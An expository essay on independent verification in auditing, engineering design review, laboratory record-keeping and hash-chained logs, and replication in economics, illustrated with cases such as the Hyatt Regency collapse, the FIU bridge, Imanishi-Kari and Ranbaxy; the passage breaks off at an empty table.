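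EY said in its defence that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties in different countries, and that even a very thorough audit may not uncover such collusion. It also said that it had discovered and reported false confirmations itself during the 2019 audit. The defence has some force, because McKesson's auditors received forged letters through an apparently direct route and were still deceived. But it explains only how a false reply might fool an auditor, and the complaint about the earlier years was that EY had not asked the bank. The refusal in 2020 also counts against the defence, since the deception failed once the banks themselves answered.

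| Case | Supposed holder of the assets | How the evidence reached the auditors | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson & Robbins | Five dummy suppliers | By post, direct to the auditors | The source |
| PFGBest | A real bank | Through the owner's post office box | The channel |
| Parmalat | A real bank | Reportedly through the company's own post | The channel |
| Wirecard, earlier years | A real bank | Reportedly from the company and its trustee | The channel, and perhaps the trustee |

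An independent channel therefore matters as much as an independent source. Auditors tend to think about the source, because a big bank has no motive to lie for a client. But U.S. Bank's honesty didn't help anyone, because Wasendorf was forging its letters.

### What auditors in the United States must do now

In 2023 the PCAOB replaced its rules on confirmation with AS 2310, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For the first time, auditors must confirm significant cash balances that outsiders hold, or else look directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source. The older requirement for customers' debts stays, except where neither method is feasible. Negative requests, which ask for a reply only if the outside party disagrees, are no longer enough on their own.

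The auditor has to choose what to confirm, make sure the request is properly addressed, send it directly and receive the reply directly. An auditor who uses a service such as Confirmation.com has to consider whether its controls would prevent anyone from intercepting or altering the messages.

These rules forbid most of what went wrong at PFGBest, but a careless auditor could still miss it. AS 2310 lists warning signs of a forged reply, including a reply that comes from a different address than the one on the request. Wasendorf's forgeries could have passed this test because the request itself was addressed to PO Box 706. To prevent this, the auditor has to find the correct address independently before sending the request.

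The cash requirement works well against the kind of failure reported at Wirecard, although the standard would not have applied there because Wirecard's shares were not registered in the United States. It works less well against McKesson's dummy suppliers or a dishonest trustee. Auditors must consider anything they know about an outside party's bias or motives, but they may know nothing. The PCAOB also considered special rules for cases where a company's managers ask the auditor not to confirm something, as McKesson's president did, but decided against them. The general duty to confirm still applies. If cash or customers' debts pose a significant risk and the auditor neither confirms them nor checks them directly, the auditor must tell the board's audit committee.

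Better wording in the standard can't ensure that auditors follow it. The previous standard already required auditors to keep control of their confirmation letters, but PCAOB inspectors still found audits in which staff at the audited company had sent the requests or received the replies.

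## Engineering drawings and independent design checks

An engineering drawing usually describes something that nobody has made yet. The designer and the factory may be in different countries, and the inspector who accepts or rejects the finished part may never speak to the designer. The designer therefore has to write the drawing as a set of requirements that the inspector can test.

Many US manufacturers follow *Dimensioning and Tolerancing* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that sets out symbols and rules for drawings and digital models. Engineers usually call it Y14.5, and ASME reaffirmed it in 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the same subject in several standards, including ISO 1101 on geometrical tolerances (2017), ISO 5459 on reference surfaces and ISO 7200 on the block of names and dates in the corner of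 the sheet.

### From intention to measurement

A drawing of a steel plate with a bolt hole shows the plate from the front, the side and above, in positions fixed by convention. American drawings place the view from the right on the right of the front view, while most European drawings place it on the left. A small symbol shows which convention applies, because a machinist who assumes the wrong one can make a mirror image of the part.

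Each dimension also needs a *tolerance*, the amount by which the real part may differ from it. Without one, "50 mm from the edge" isn't testable, because every hole would fail if the inspector measured finely enough.

Say the centre of the hole should be 50.00 mm from the left edge and 30.00 mm from the bottom edge, and the inspector measures 50.08 mm and 29.94 mm. By Pythagoras, the centre is 0.10 mm from where it should be. Y14.5 expresses a position tolerance as the diameter of a round zone about the ideal centre, so the inspector doubles that distance:

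$$2\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.06^2} = 0.20 \text{ mm}$$

The hole passes if the tolerance zone on the drawing is 0.25 mm and fails if it is 0.15 mm. The inspector can decide this without knowing what the plate is for.

The tolerance zone is round because a bolt's fit depends mainly on how far the hole is from its ideal centre, whatever the direction. A drawing that allows ±0.08 mm horizontally and vertically makes the zone a square instead. A hole 0.08 mm off in both directions would then pass, at 0.11 mm from the ideal centre, while a hole 0.09 mm off in only one direction would fail although it is closer.

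The result also depends on how the inspector holds the plate. Suppose its corner is a tenth of a degree off square. An inspector who lines up the bottom edge first and one who lines up the left edge first will hold the plate at different angles. The hole is about 58 mm from the corner, so its measured position will differ between them by about 0.10 mm, as much as the error in the example. To prevent this, the designer labels certain surfaces as *datums* (reference surfaces) and fixes the order in which the inspector lines them up.

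A drawing should also name the standard it follows. Suppose a drawing allows a pin to be between 9.9 and 10.1 mm thick. Under the ASME default, a pin that is 10.1 mm thick along its whole length must be perfectly straight, so that it would fit a perfect 10.1 mm hole. Under the ISO default, the same pin may be bent unless the designer adds a further requirement.

Tolerances also add up. If three parts sit on top of one another and each may be 0.1 mm too thick or too thin, the stack can be off by 0.3 mm at worst. Errors that are independent and centred on zero will partly cancel, so designers often take the root of the sum of their squares:

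$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.17 \text{ mm}$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution and ±0.1 mm covers three standard deviations for each part, about 3 stacks in 1,000 will be off by more than 0.17 mm. A designer who relies on this is assuming that the factory's errors will follow that pattern. One worn machine might make all three parts 0.08 mm too thick. Every part would pass inspection, but every stack would be 0.24 mm too thick.

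A drawing's revision block lists each change, its date and who approved it, so the factory and the inspector can check that they are using the same version. The drafter, the checker and the approver each sign, which separates their duties as in bookkeeping, but an outsider can't tell from a signature what the signer did before signing.

An inspector with a good drawing can check whether a part matches it, which is a test of external consistency. This check doesn't establish that the design is sound, because a part made exactly as drawn can still be too weak.

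### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. One had crossed the lobby at the fourth floor and the other directly below it, at the second. The original design hung both from the roof on six long steel rods. Each rod passed through a beam of the upper walkway and then a beam of the lower one, and each beam rested on a nut and washer.

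The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of shorter rods. One set would run from the roof to the upper walkway, and the other from the upper walkway to the lower. If each walkway puts a load $W$ on each rod, the loads compare as follows:

| Place | One long rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod above the upper walkway | 2W | 2W |
| Connection at the upper walkway's beam | W | 2W |
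| Connection at the lower walkway's beam | W | W |

With the change, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so the connection at the upper beam has to hold up both. The change can look harmless because the roof and the upper rods carry the same load either way.

According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the connection in the original rod arrangement would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. Changing the rods doubled the load on the connection, which left it with about 30% of the strength it needed. It failed under a load of at most 31% of the strength expected under the code. The Bureau estimated from a television crew's videotape that 63 people were on the two walkways, and concluded that the original rod arrangement would have held that load. As built, the walkways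 could barely hold their own weight. The results of simple tests on replicas, described in *Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse*, were generally consistent with the Bureau's conclusions.

The people who reviewed Havens's *shop drawings*, which show how a fabricator will make the steelwork, could have prevented the collapse. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped these drawings. Inspecting the steel more closely would not have helped much, because the Bureau found that neither materials nor workmanship had played a significant role.

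The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the structural engineering firm G.C.E. came to approve the shop drawings. A technician compared the sizes and materials with those on the design drawings. He noticed that two rods had replaced one and asked the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, about it. Duncan told him that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". Calculations were needed to show that the change mattered, and the court inferred that Duncan had never done them. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of this kind of connection.

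It was not even clear who was supposed to design the connection. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to do it. Havens understood the drawings to mean that Duncan had already done it, and the state commission that heard the case agreed with Havens. Duncan's preliminary sketches also included some information about loads that he left off the final drawings. Havens could tell from the drawings what shape to make, but not whether anyone had calculated its strength.

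G.C.E. had another chance during construction, when the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner and architect paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium, and its president, Jack Gillum, promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm then told the owner in writing, "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory", but it had checked only the roof steel.

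After the collapse, the engineers argued that their stamp on the shop drawings read "Reviewed" and not "Approved", according to the EJCDC, an American committee that publishes standard engineering contracts. The licensing board rejected this argument, and both men lost their licences. The owner could not have learned from either word whether anyone had calculated the strength of the connection.

### Calculating the design again

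A second engineer can check a design by reading the designer's calculations or by doing new ones. Reading is quicker and catches arithmetic errors, but the reader may accept the designer's choice of which loads matter and which parts carry them. An engineer who starts from the drawings has to make those choices again. If the two answers differ widely, at least one is wrong, and the engineers can trace where the calculations diverged.

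In Germany, a *Prüfingenieur* (proof engineer) checks the structural calculations and drawings of larger or riskier buildings. Proof engineers are experienced structural engineers recognized by the state for this work. They often do their own calculations for the most important parts and compare the results with the designer's. The same engineer may also visit the site to check that the builders are following the drawings.

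British highway authorities sort structures into four categories, from 0 to 3, by how complex and unusual they are. In categories 0 and 1, another engineer from the design team can check the design. Category 2 requires a separate team, which may belong to the same firm, while category 3 requires a different firm. Similar categories apply to temporary works, such as the supports under fresh concrete. For the more demanding checks, the checker is supposed to work from the drawings and the agreed design criteria, without using the designer's calculations.

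A second calculation can still repeat the first one's mistake if both engineers rely on the same faulty rule or incorrect site information. It also covers only the parts of the structure that the checker decides to calculate. Collapses can show how a check fails, but they are poor evidence of how often checks work, because an error that a checker finds before construction seldom gets a public report.

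### The FIU bridge

On 15 March 2018, a footbridge under construction at Florida International University (FIU) in Miami fell onto a road open to traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. An outside firm had reviewed and certified the design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, examined the design and the review in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

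The bridge was a concrete truss, with sloping members between the deck and a canopy. Near the north end, one of these members met the deck at about 32 degrees. It pressed down on the joint, which helped to hold it together, but also pushed it sideways. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had to make sure that the joint would not slide. With the values FIGG chose for adhesion (none) and friction (a factor of 1), the American bridge code gives the joint's resistance, before a final reduction of 10%, as

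$$V = A f_y + P_c$$

Here $A$ is the area of steel bars crossing the joint, $f_y$ is the stress at which the steel yields, and $P_c$ is the permanent force pressing the joint together. FIGG provided 4.8 square inches of steel with a yield stress of 60 kips per square inch (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), so the steel supplied only 288 kips. Most of the calculated resistance had to come from $P_c$.

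Engineers usually multiply a structure's weight by a safety factor such as 1.25, which is cautious when the weight might break something. But here the weight helps by pressing the joint together, so the cautious factor is below 1, such as 0.9. FIGG used 1.25 and also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. Someone who checked only the multiplication would have found nothing wrong.

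FIGG also underestimated the sideways force. Its design used a figure below 1,000 kips for this joint, although one of its own computer models gave about 2,000. The NTSB could not find out why FIGG ignored the higher figure. After the collapse, four staff members at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge in different software and got results between 1,806 and 1,846 kips. They knew which joint had failed, so this was not a fair test of what a reviewer would have found beforehand. But their results were within about 2% of one another and nearly double the design figure, and independent recalculation should expose that sort of disagreement. The agency calculated that the joint needed about 13 square inches of steel on top of the 4.8 it had.

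Florida's rules required an independent firm to verify the design using different programs and methods from the designer's. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices until the state objected. FIGG then asked outside firms for bids. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger soon agreed to do the work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten, with no formal change to its scope.

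Louis Berger built its own model in different software and used it to calculate the forces in the members of the finished bridge. But it did not check whether the joints could carry those forces, and it did not analyse the bridge at each stage of construction. The bridge failed at a joint during construction.

Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money this would take. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract, and the design rules that applied to the review required an analysis of the construction stages. Louis Berger's failure to check the joints was slightly more excusable, because Florida's manual did not specifically require reviewers to check all of them. The NTSB thought that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse, and recommended adding one.

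Louis Berger nevertheless signed and sealed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. When the plans were 90% complete, the state should also have received a table of the reviewer's comments and FIGG's replies, but officials let FIGG submit the plans for the main structure without it. A table with no comments on the joints might have prompted somebody to ask about them. The state also didn't check its own files, which recorded that in 2013 it had turned down Louis Berger's application to do this type of work. Its website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified.

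Inspecting the construction would not have revealed FIGG's errors either. The concrete and steel met the specifications in laboratory tests, and the investigators found no significant differences between the steel bars in the joint and those on the plans. FIGG's calculation assumed that the builders would roughen the concrete surface where the sloping member met the deck, and they had not. But FIGG had asked for roughening only at certain other joints, so an inspector comparing this joint with the drawings would have had no grounds to object. The NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface.

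The joint cracked on 24 February, when workers removed the temporary supports. The cracks grew after the span was in place over the road, eventually to more than 40 times the width engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete. On the day of the collapse, FIGG had a crew tighten the steel rods inside the sloping member again, probably to press the joint together. Because of the member's angle, each extra pound of pressure on the joint added about 1.6 pounds of sideways force.

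FIGG regarded this as restoring the bridge to an earlier condition, not as a design change, which would have needed another independent review. The NTSB disagreed, because the cracks had already altered the joint and the bridge now rested on different supports. Duncan had made a similar judgement when he told the technician that two rods were basically the same as one. If only a design change triggers a new check, the designer can avoid the check by deciding that the design hasn't changed.

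## Laboratory notebooks and audit trails

A second engineer can redo a design calculation from the drawings years later, but an experiment is harder to revisit because the samples may have spoiled and the animals may have died. Anyone who wants to know what happened depends on a *contemporaneous record*, one made at the time of the work. Laboratory notebooks are supposed to be such records, and most of the rules for keeping them make the entries harder to change later.

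### What each rule prevents

Suppose a chemist measures a yield of 41% and wishes a month later that it had been 61%. If his notebook has sewn-in, numbered pages, he can't tear out the page without leaving a gap, and he can't insert a replacement. Because he wrote in ink, he can't erase the figure. The rules let him correct a mistake by drawing a single line through it and adding the new figure, his initials and the date. The old figure stays legible, so a reader can judge whether it was an error or an unwelcome result.

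The chemist also has to fill the pages in order and rule a line through any unused space. Otherwise he could leave half a page blank in March and use it in June for an experiment he claims to have done in March. Dating each entry lets a reader compare it with other records, such as an instrument's printout or the delivery note for a chemical. A colleague who took no part in the work then reads the page, signs it and dates the signature. After that, the chemist can't replace the page without the colleague's help.

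In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) describe this kind of notebook as an accepted way to prove when somebody had an idea. They point out that it works because tampering leaves marks on paper and another party sees the record.

None of these rules stops the chemist from writing 61% in the first place. His notebook is a *self-reported record*, an account of the work written by whoever did it. A witness who only reads the page can't tell whether the account is true.

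### Notebooks in patent disputes

American companies had a financial reason to follow these rules. The United States used to give a patent to the first person to invent something, while most other countries gave it to the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an *interference* to decide who had invented it first.

Say Ann had an idea in March and got it to work in December, while Ben had the same idea in June and got it to work in October. Although Ben finished first, Ann could still win the patent by proving that she had the idea before him and had worked on it with reasonable diligence from just before June until December. She could lose it if her notebook had an unexplained gap during that time.

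Ann stood to gain from her own story, so she also needed *corroboration*, meaning evidence that did not come from her alone. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), colleagues had signed an inventor's notebook pages as "read and understood". The federal appeals court for patents held that the signatures proved only that the pages existed by the date of signing. A witness who had watched the experiment or seen its result could help corroborate it.

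The America Invents Act of 2011 largely removed this reason for keeping notebooks. For applications under its new rules, which took effect on 16 March 2013, the patent goes to the first inventor to file. If Ben files in October and Ann in December, Ben normally gets the patent, even if Ann's notebook shows that she invented first. Ann can still challenge him by claiming that he got the idea from her. Her notebook would help prove that she had the idea, but she would also need evidence that she had told him.

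### The Imanishi-Kari case

University scientists who didn't expect to patent anything had less reason to keep such careful notebooks. In 1986 the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four colleagues published a paper in *Cell* on antibodies in genetically altered mice. A junior researcher, Margot O'Toole, found 17 notebook pages that seemed inconsistent with the paper. Scientists at Tufts, MIT and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed the work and found errors but no misconduct.

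A congressional committee thought these inquiries inadequate and, as MIT News recounts, brought in the Secret Service to examine the notebooks. In 1994 the government's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) concluded that Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data and joined in proposing to bar her from federal grants for ten years. She appealed, and a panel of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board cleared her in 1996 (*Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582*).

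Much of the dispute was about the paper tapes on which Imanishi-Kari's gamma counters printed their measurements of radioactivity. She labeled the tapes with the materials she had used but seldom dated them, and she left them loose in her office or in folders. She pasted them onto pages, often much later, so that she could compare experiments. Baltimore testified that some tapes were yellowing on her window sill, but that she could find the relevant data as fast as if she had a notebook in front of her.

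In 1988, after Congress subpoenaed her records, a lawyer advised her to organise them in ring binders so that others could follow them. She took apart her spiral notebook, which held her procedures and some of her dates, and filed its pages by topic in a binder. This made the science easier to follow but broke up the only running record she had kept.

The Secret Service accepted that the tapes were genuine. Its examiners argued that some of the dates were false, and the panel answered their main findings like this:

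| What the examiners found | What could innocently explain it |
|---|---|
| Greenish tape on pages dated 1985, although the other notebooks had none dated after January 1984 | Researchers took notebooks away when they left MIT and often threw tapes out, and somebody may have used up an old roll |
| Ink on those tapes that matched much older tapes, but not others from the same period | Staff swapped printers and ribbons without recording it, and dry ribbons keep for years |
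| The same kinds of pad paper and pen ink on pages dated 1984 and 1986 | Laboratories buy pads and pens in bulk |
| Impressions of writing from a page dated 1986 on a page dated 1984 | She may have stacked the pages, or folded a blank sheet back over an older one |

The examiners also assumed that the binder was meant to be a chronological record, written up as the experiments happened. They based this on a letter from her former lawyer, who said that the notebooks were contemporaneous but then admitted to "some difficulty" with the word. He wrote that, strictly, only the printouts and X-rays were made at the time of the experiments. To find out what a normal notebook looked like, the examiners collected about 60 from MIT. Some had bound, numbered pages in order, and others were folders of loose papers with dates years apart.

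One examiner conceded that no single test would have convinced him of fabrication, but thought the tests were convincing together. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board replied that insignificant tests do not necessarily add up to a significant one. Weak evidence sometimes does add up. If three independent findings are each twice as likely under fabrication as under honest work, together they are eight times as likely:

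$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$$

But if Imanishi-Kari wrote up old data in 1986, as she said she may have, then matching paper, matching ink and impressions in the wrong order are all unsurprising. Each ratio is then close to 1, and so is their product. The panel had the stronger argument, because one innocent explanation covered several of the findings.

The panel found that ORI had not proved its charges, which is weaker than finding that every entry was correct. It acknowledged that no hearing could completely rule out wrongdoing and that some oddities might never be explained. It also pointed out that two-thirds of the notebook's data went unchallenged and that many of the disputed results did not help the paper. In *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter criticizing the ruling, Ehrlich notes that two of the three panelists were lawyers from the health department, which had brought the case.

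A dated, witnessed notebook might have quickly settled the Imanishi-Kari case, which instead took a decade and a 28-day hearing. The Secret Service had similar trouble with its own records. Many of the plates from its ink tests had broken or faded, and one examiner said he sometimes relied on "cryptic" notes that nobody else should try to interpret. He repeated the critical tests and said they confirmed his conclusions. Imanishi-Kari had long offered to let investigators repeat her experiments, but as far as the panel knew, nobody accepted.

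### Schön's missing records

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, had almost no records that others could examine. Between 1998 and 2001 he reported striking results on transistors made from organic materials, which other laboratories struggled to reproduce. In 2002 outside physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical noise, which is random and should differ between real experiments.

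Bell Labs asked a committee led by the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley to investigate. Schön had not systematically kept laboratory notebooks. He had deleted nearly all his raw data files, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and he could not produce a working device for anyone to test. None of his co-authors had witnessed the most important measurements. The committee still found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations, mostly by comparing his published figures with one another and with known physics.

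Schön's case is a reason to treat missing records as a problem before anyone suspects fraud. A dishonest researcher can destroy incriminating records and claim the disk was full, and an honest researcher who discards her records has no evidence to defend herself with. Schön's co-authors could have asked to see the raw data when the results were new.

### From Industrial Bio-Test to Good Laboratory Practice

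Regulators deciding whether a drug or pesticide is safe cannot leave record-keeping to a researcher's habits. Manufacturers usually pay for the animal tests and submit the reports. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was one of the largest American laboratories doing this work.

In 1976 an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) became suspicious of an IBT report on a drug study in rats, and inspectors checked the underlying records. Staff had replaced dead animals without saying so and reported results for tests that nobody had done. Some animals had rotted before anyone examined them and were recorded as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". A jury convicted three former IBT managers in 1983, and government reviewers rejected many of the laboratory's studies. The fraud was not especially clever, but regulators had mostly read the finished reports,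 which were much tidier than the records behind them.

Several cases, of which IBT was the most notorious, led the FDA to issue its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1978, effective the next year. Problems at the drug company G. D. Searle were another. The rules apply to laboratory and animal studies of safety that support applications to the FDA, so they would not have covered Imanishi-Kari's or Schön's research.

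Under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a laboratory must write a plan for each study before the study starts and put one named scientist in charge. Staff record data promptly, legibly and in ink, and they sign or initial and date each entry. Anyone who corrects a figure must leave the old one readable and give a reason. A quality assurance unit, whose members do not work on the study, inspects the work and compares the final report with the raw data. The laboratory then keeps the records and specimens so that FDA inspectors can make the same comparison.

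GLP would have made IBT's frauds much harder to hide, since somebody outside the study would have checked on the animals. It does less to ensure that a study is valid, because a laboratory can follow every rule and still use too few rats to detect a real danger.

### ALCOA and electronic records

In the early 1990s the FDA's Stan Woollen summed up what inspectors wanted from a record in the acronym ALCOA, which other regulators later adopted. Suppose an analyst weighs a sample and records 0.512 g:

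| Criterion | What the record of the weighing needs |
|---|---|
| Attributable | It identifies the analyst and the balance |
| Legible | A reader can make out the figure, including after a correction |
| Contemporaneous | The analyst wrote it down during the weighing |
| Original | It is the first record or a verified copy, not a tidied version of a note on a paper towel |
| Accurate | The sample really weighed 0.512 g |

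An inspector can judge from the page alone whether a record is attributable and legible. Checking that it is also contemporaneous, original and accurate takes other evidence, such as a printout from the balance, because these criteria concern what happened in the laboratory. Many regulators now use a longer version of these ALCOA criteria, called ALCOA+, under which records should also be complete, consistent, enduring and available.

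Computers removed the protection of ink and paper, because a new number in a database can replace an old one without a trace. The FDA's 1997 rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires an *audit trail*, a record of who did what and when that lets people trace a result back to its sources. The computer must generate the trail itself, with the date and time of every entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. The laboratory must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect it. In 2003 the agency said it would use its discretion in enforcing parts of the rule, including the audit trail requirement, although other rules still required laboratories to keep reliable records.

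If an analyst changes a result from 398 to 428, the audit trail should show the analyst's name, the time and both numbers. The trail may not help if the analyst uses a colleague's password, an administrator has switched the trail off, or the sample is tested on an instrument that isn't connected to the system.

### Ranbaxy

The Indian drug maker Ranbaxy sold generic medicines in the United States while these rules were in force. Drug companies have to run *stability tests*, storing samples at a set temperature and humidity and testing them at intervals to see how long the medicine keeps its strength. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, the company ran some tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. It also ran tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart.

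Three results from one day are almost useless for showing how a drug changes over nine months, even if the analyst measured each one perfectly. Some samples had also been kept in a refrigerator for unknown periods, outside the conditions approved for the test. Cold slows many chemical reactions, so those samples may have degraded less than they would have under the approved conditions.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* describes backdated tests and test data for samples that never existed. The 2012 decree required Ranbaxy to have an outside expert audit its applications, to withdraw any that contained false data, and to set up a separate office of data reliability. The next year, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in a $500 million settlement described in Skadden's *Ranbaxy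 Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

A whistleblower's 2007 lawsuit had brought much of this to light, according to CBS News' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*. The case is therefore poor evidence that record-keeping rules work on their own. But once investigators knew where to look, they could compare the dates in the reports with the dates of the tests.

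### Logs that expose later changes

A company that controls its own computers can alter its audit trail along with the data. Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital substitute for the notebook's sewn-in pages, and their solution relies on a *hash function*, which turns a document of any length into a short string called its hash. Anyone can compute the hash quickly, but it should be practically impossible to find two documents with the same hash.

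In a *hash chain*, each entry stores a hash that depends on the entry before it. A toy version with three-digit hashes is simple enough to work out by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry, and keep the last three digits, starting from an agreed value of 100. A laboratory tests one tablet a day, and each tablet should contain at least 400 mg of a drug:

| Day | Original entry (mg) | Original hash | Altered entry (mg) | Recalculated hash |
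|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 412 | 112 | 412 | 112 |
| Tuesday | 398 | 182 | 428 | 212 |
| Wednesday | 405 | 679 | 405 | 889 |

For example, Tuesday's original hash comes from 7 × 112 + 398 = 1,182. On Wednesday evening the laboratory sends its latest hash, 679, to an outsider.

Suppose someone changes Tuesday's failing result to 428 on Thursday. If he leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates Tuesday's hash gets 212 instead of the recorded 182. If he also recalculates the later hashes, the log is consistent again, but its final hash is 889 and the outsider has 679. By keeping that one number, the outsider makes changes to any earlier entry detectable without ever seeing the test results.

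Now suppose the analyst wrote down 428 on Tuesday when the tablet contained 398 mg. The laboratory would calculate 889 on Wednesday and send it to the outsider. Every later check would succeed, because the chain shows only that nobody has changed the entry since. A log that an AI agent writes about its own work has the same limitation.

The toy function is also far too weak. If Monday's entry becomes 408 and Tuesday's 426, the chain still ends in 679, and all three tablets pass. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, makes such substitutes infeasible to find. Hash functions can become insecure over time, so Haber and Stornetta suggested stamping old certificates again with a new function before anyone breaks the old one. Cryptographers later broke MD4, which the two had cited as reasonably secure.

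The outsider might be dishonest too. In Haber and Stornetta's first scheme, customers send the hashes of their documents to a time-stamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing the time, the customer's hash and information from the previous certificate. It then tells the customer who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for hers, which should contain the matching hash. To backdate a document for a customer, the service would have to invent a chain of false customers long enough to exhaust "the most suspicious challenger", because real customers already hold the certificates from that time.

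Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's hash determines, effectively at random, which other users must sign and date it. If one user in ten is dishonest and ten must sign, a cheat would expect to try 10 billion hashes before finding one that selects only accomplices. Clark and Wilson had suggested assigning clerks at random for much the same reason.

Publishing a hash makes it even harder to deny. Surety, the company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing one each week in the *New York Times* in 1995. Dave Bayer, Stuart Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to prove a document existed *before* a certain time, its owner has to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash. Proving that it was created *after* a certain time requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's share prices.

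A hash chain works best if the laboratory lodges hashes often and routinely. If it sends one only on Fridays, staff have until Friday to change Monday's results. Haber and Stornetta observe that a company seldom knows in advance which of its documents will prove incriminating, so if it lodges hashes routinely, it will already have lodged the hash of a document by the time it wants to alter it. They suggest adding every document's hash to a daily log and time-stamping only the log, which would also reveal if a document later went missing. The outsider should accept only one chain from each laboratory, because a cheat could otherwise lodge several versions and later produce whichever one suits him.

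At Ranbaxy, a routine like this would have exposed the backdating, because a test run in September could not have appeared in a log lodged in June. Staff could still have invented the result in June, before they knew what the real test would show. The chain would have preserved the invented number, and somebody would have had to ask for the tablets to discover that it was false.

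## Replication packages in empirical research

Economists and political scientists often do their analysis entirely on a computer, so other people can repeat it years later if the researchers share what they used. A *replication package* contains the data, the code that produces the published results from it, and written instructions, usually in a file called README.

Suppose a study of five people on a training scheme reports that their yearly pay rose by £920 on average. The package lists the rises as £100, £200, £100, £200 and £4,000. Other researchers can test the claim in several ways:

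- **Reproducing** the result means running the same analysis on the same data. The average comes out at £920 again.
- **Testing its robustness** means keeping the data but changing a choice in the analysis that could reasonably have gone another way. Without the fifth person, the average is only £150.
- **Replicating** the study means collecting new data, perhaps from next year's trainees.

Reproduction takes the least work of these tests, but it checks only internal consistency. If somebody typed £4,000 instead of £400, everyone who runs the code will get an average of £920 when the true average is £200.

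### What the AEA's data editor does

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes some of the leading economics journals, began requiring authors to provide their materials in 2004. According to Vilhuber (2022), this made packages easier to get but not necessarily easier to reproduce. In 2018 the AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor, and his team began checking papers before final acceptance.

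Authors submit the package once a journal has conditionally accepted the paper. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* calls for the programs that build the final dataset from the raw data and the programs that produce the results. A checker follows the README, runs the code and compares the output with the paper. The checker then reports anything that is missing or doesn't match, and the authors fix the problems and resubmit. The AEA Data Editor counts 4,470 such reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, and now handles about 400 articles a year.

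Undergraduates do almost all of these checks after about 20 hours of training. Few of them could have written the papers, but they only have to find out whether the files reproduce the published numbers, not judge whether the economics is good.

The American Economic Association sometimes asks an outsider to check a replication package. Under its *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, the outsider may not take code or instructions directly from the author and must report any contact with them. Otherwise the author could explain a missing step in an email, and the next reader would get stuck at the same place.

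Many economists work with tax, health or company records that they aren't allowed to share. They still have to provide their code and explain how others could get access to the data. An outsider who has access can then run the code. If nobody suitable has access, the check is much weaker. The economist Seibold, who used confidential German pension records, had to visit the State Pension Fund for a week to run his own package in full. He found a small error and told the editor. The AEA could only check the package manually, but it still found that parts were missing.

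### How often results can be reproduced

In 1986 William Dewald, Jerry Thursby and Richard Anderson examined the first 54 studies covered by a data policy at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. Only eight included enough material to attempt a reproduction. Bruce McCullough and co-authors (2006) found that two-thirds of the relevant articles in the same journal still had no data and code in its archive. Andrew Chang and Phillip Li (2015) tried to reproduce the results of macroeconomics papers from 13 journals.

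Ana Trisovic and co-authors (2022) tested only whether code would run. They automatically ran files written in R, a statistical programming language, from the Harvard Dataverse archive. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, recruited more than 700 reviewers to test articles from before and after the journal *Management Science* made packages compulsory in 2019.

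Three larger projects published results in 2026. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues organised teams to reanalyse recent articles from leading journals (*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, 2026). Miske, Abatayo and colleagues drew a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). *Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted system to rerun analyses from the top three political science journals.

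| Test | Sample | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
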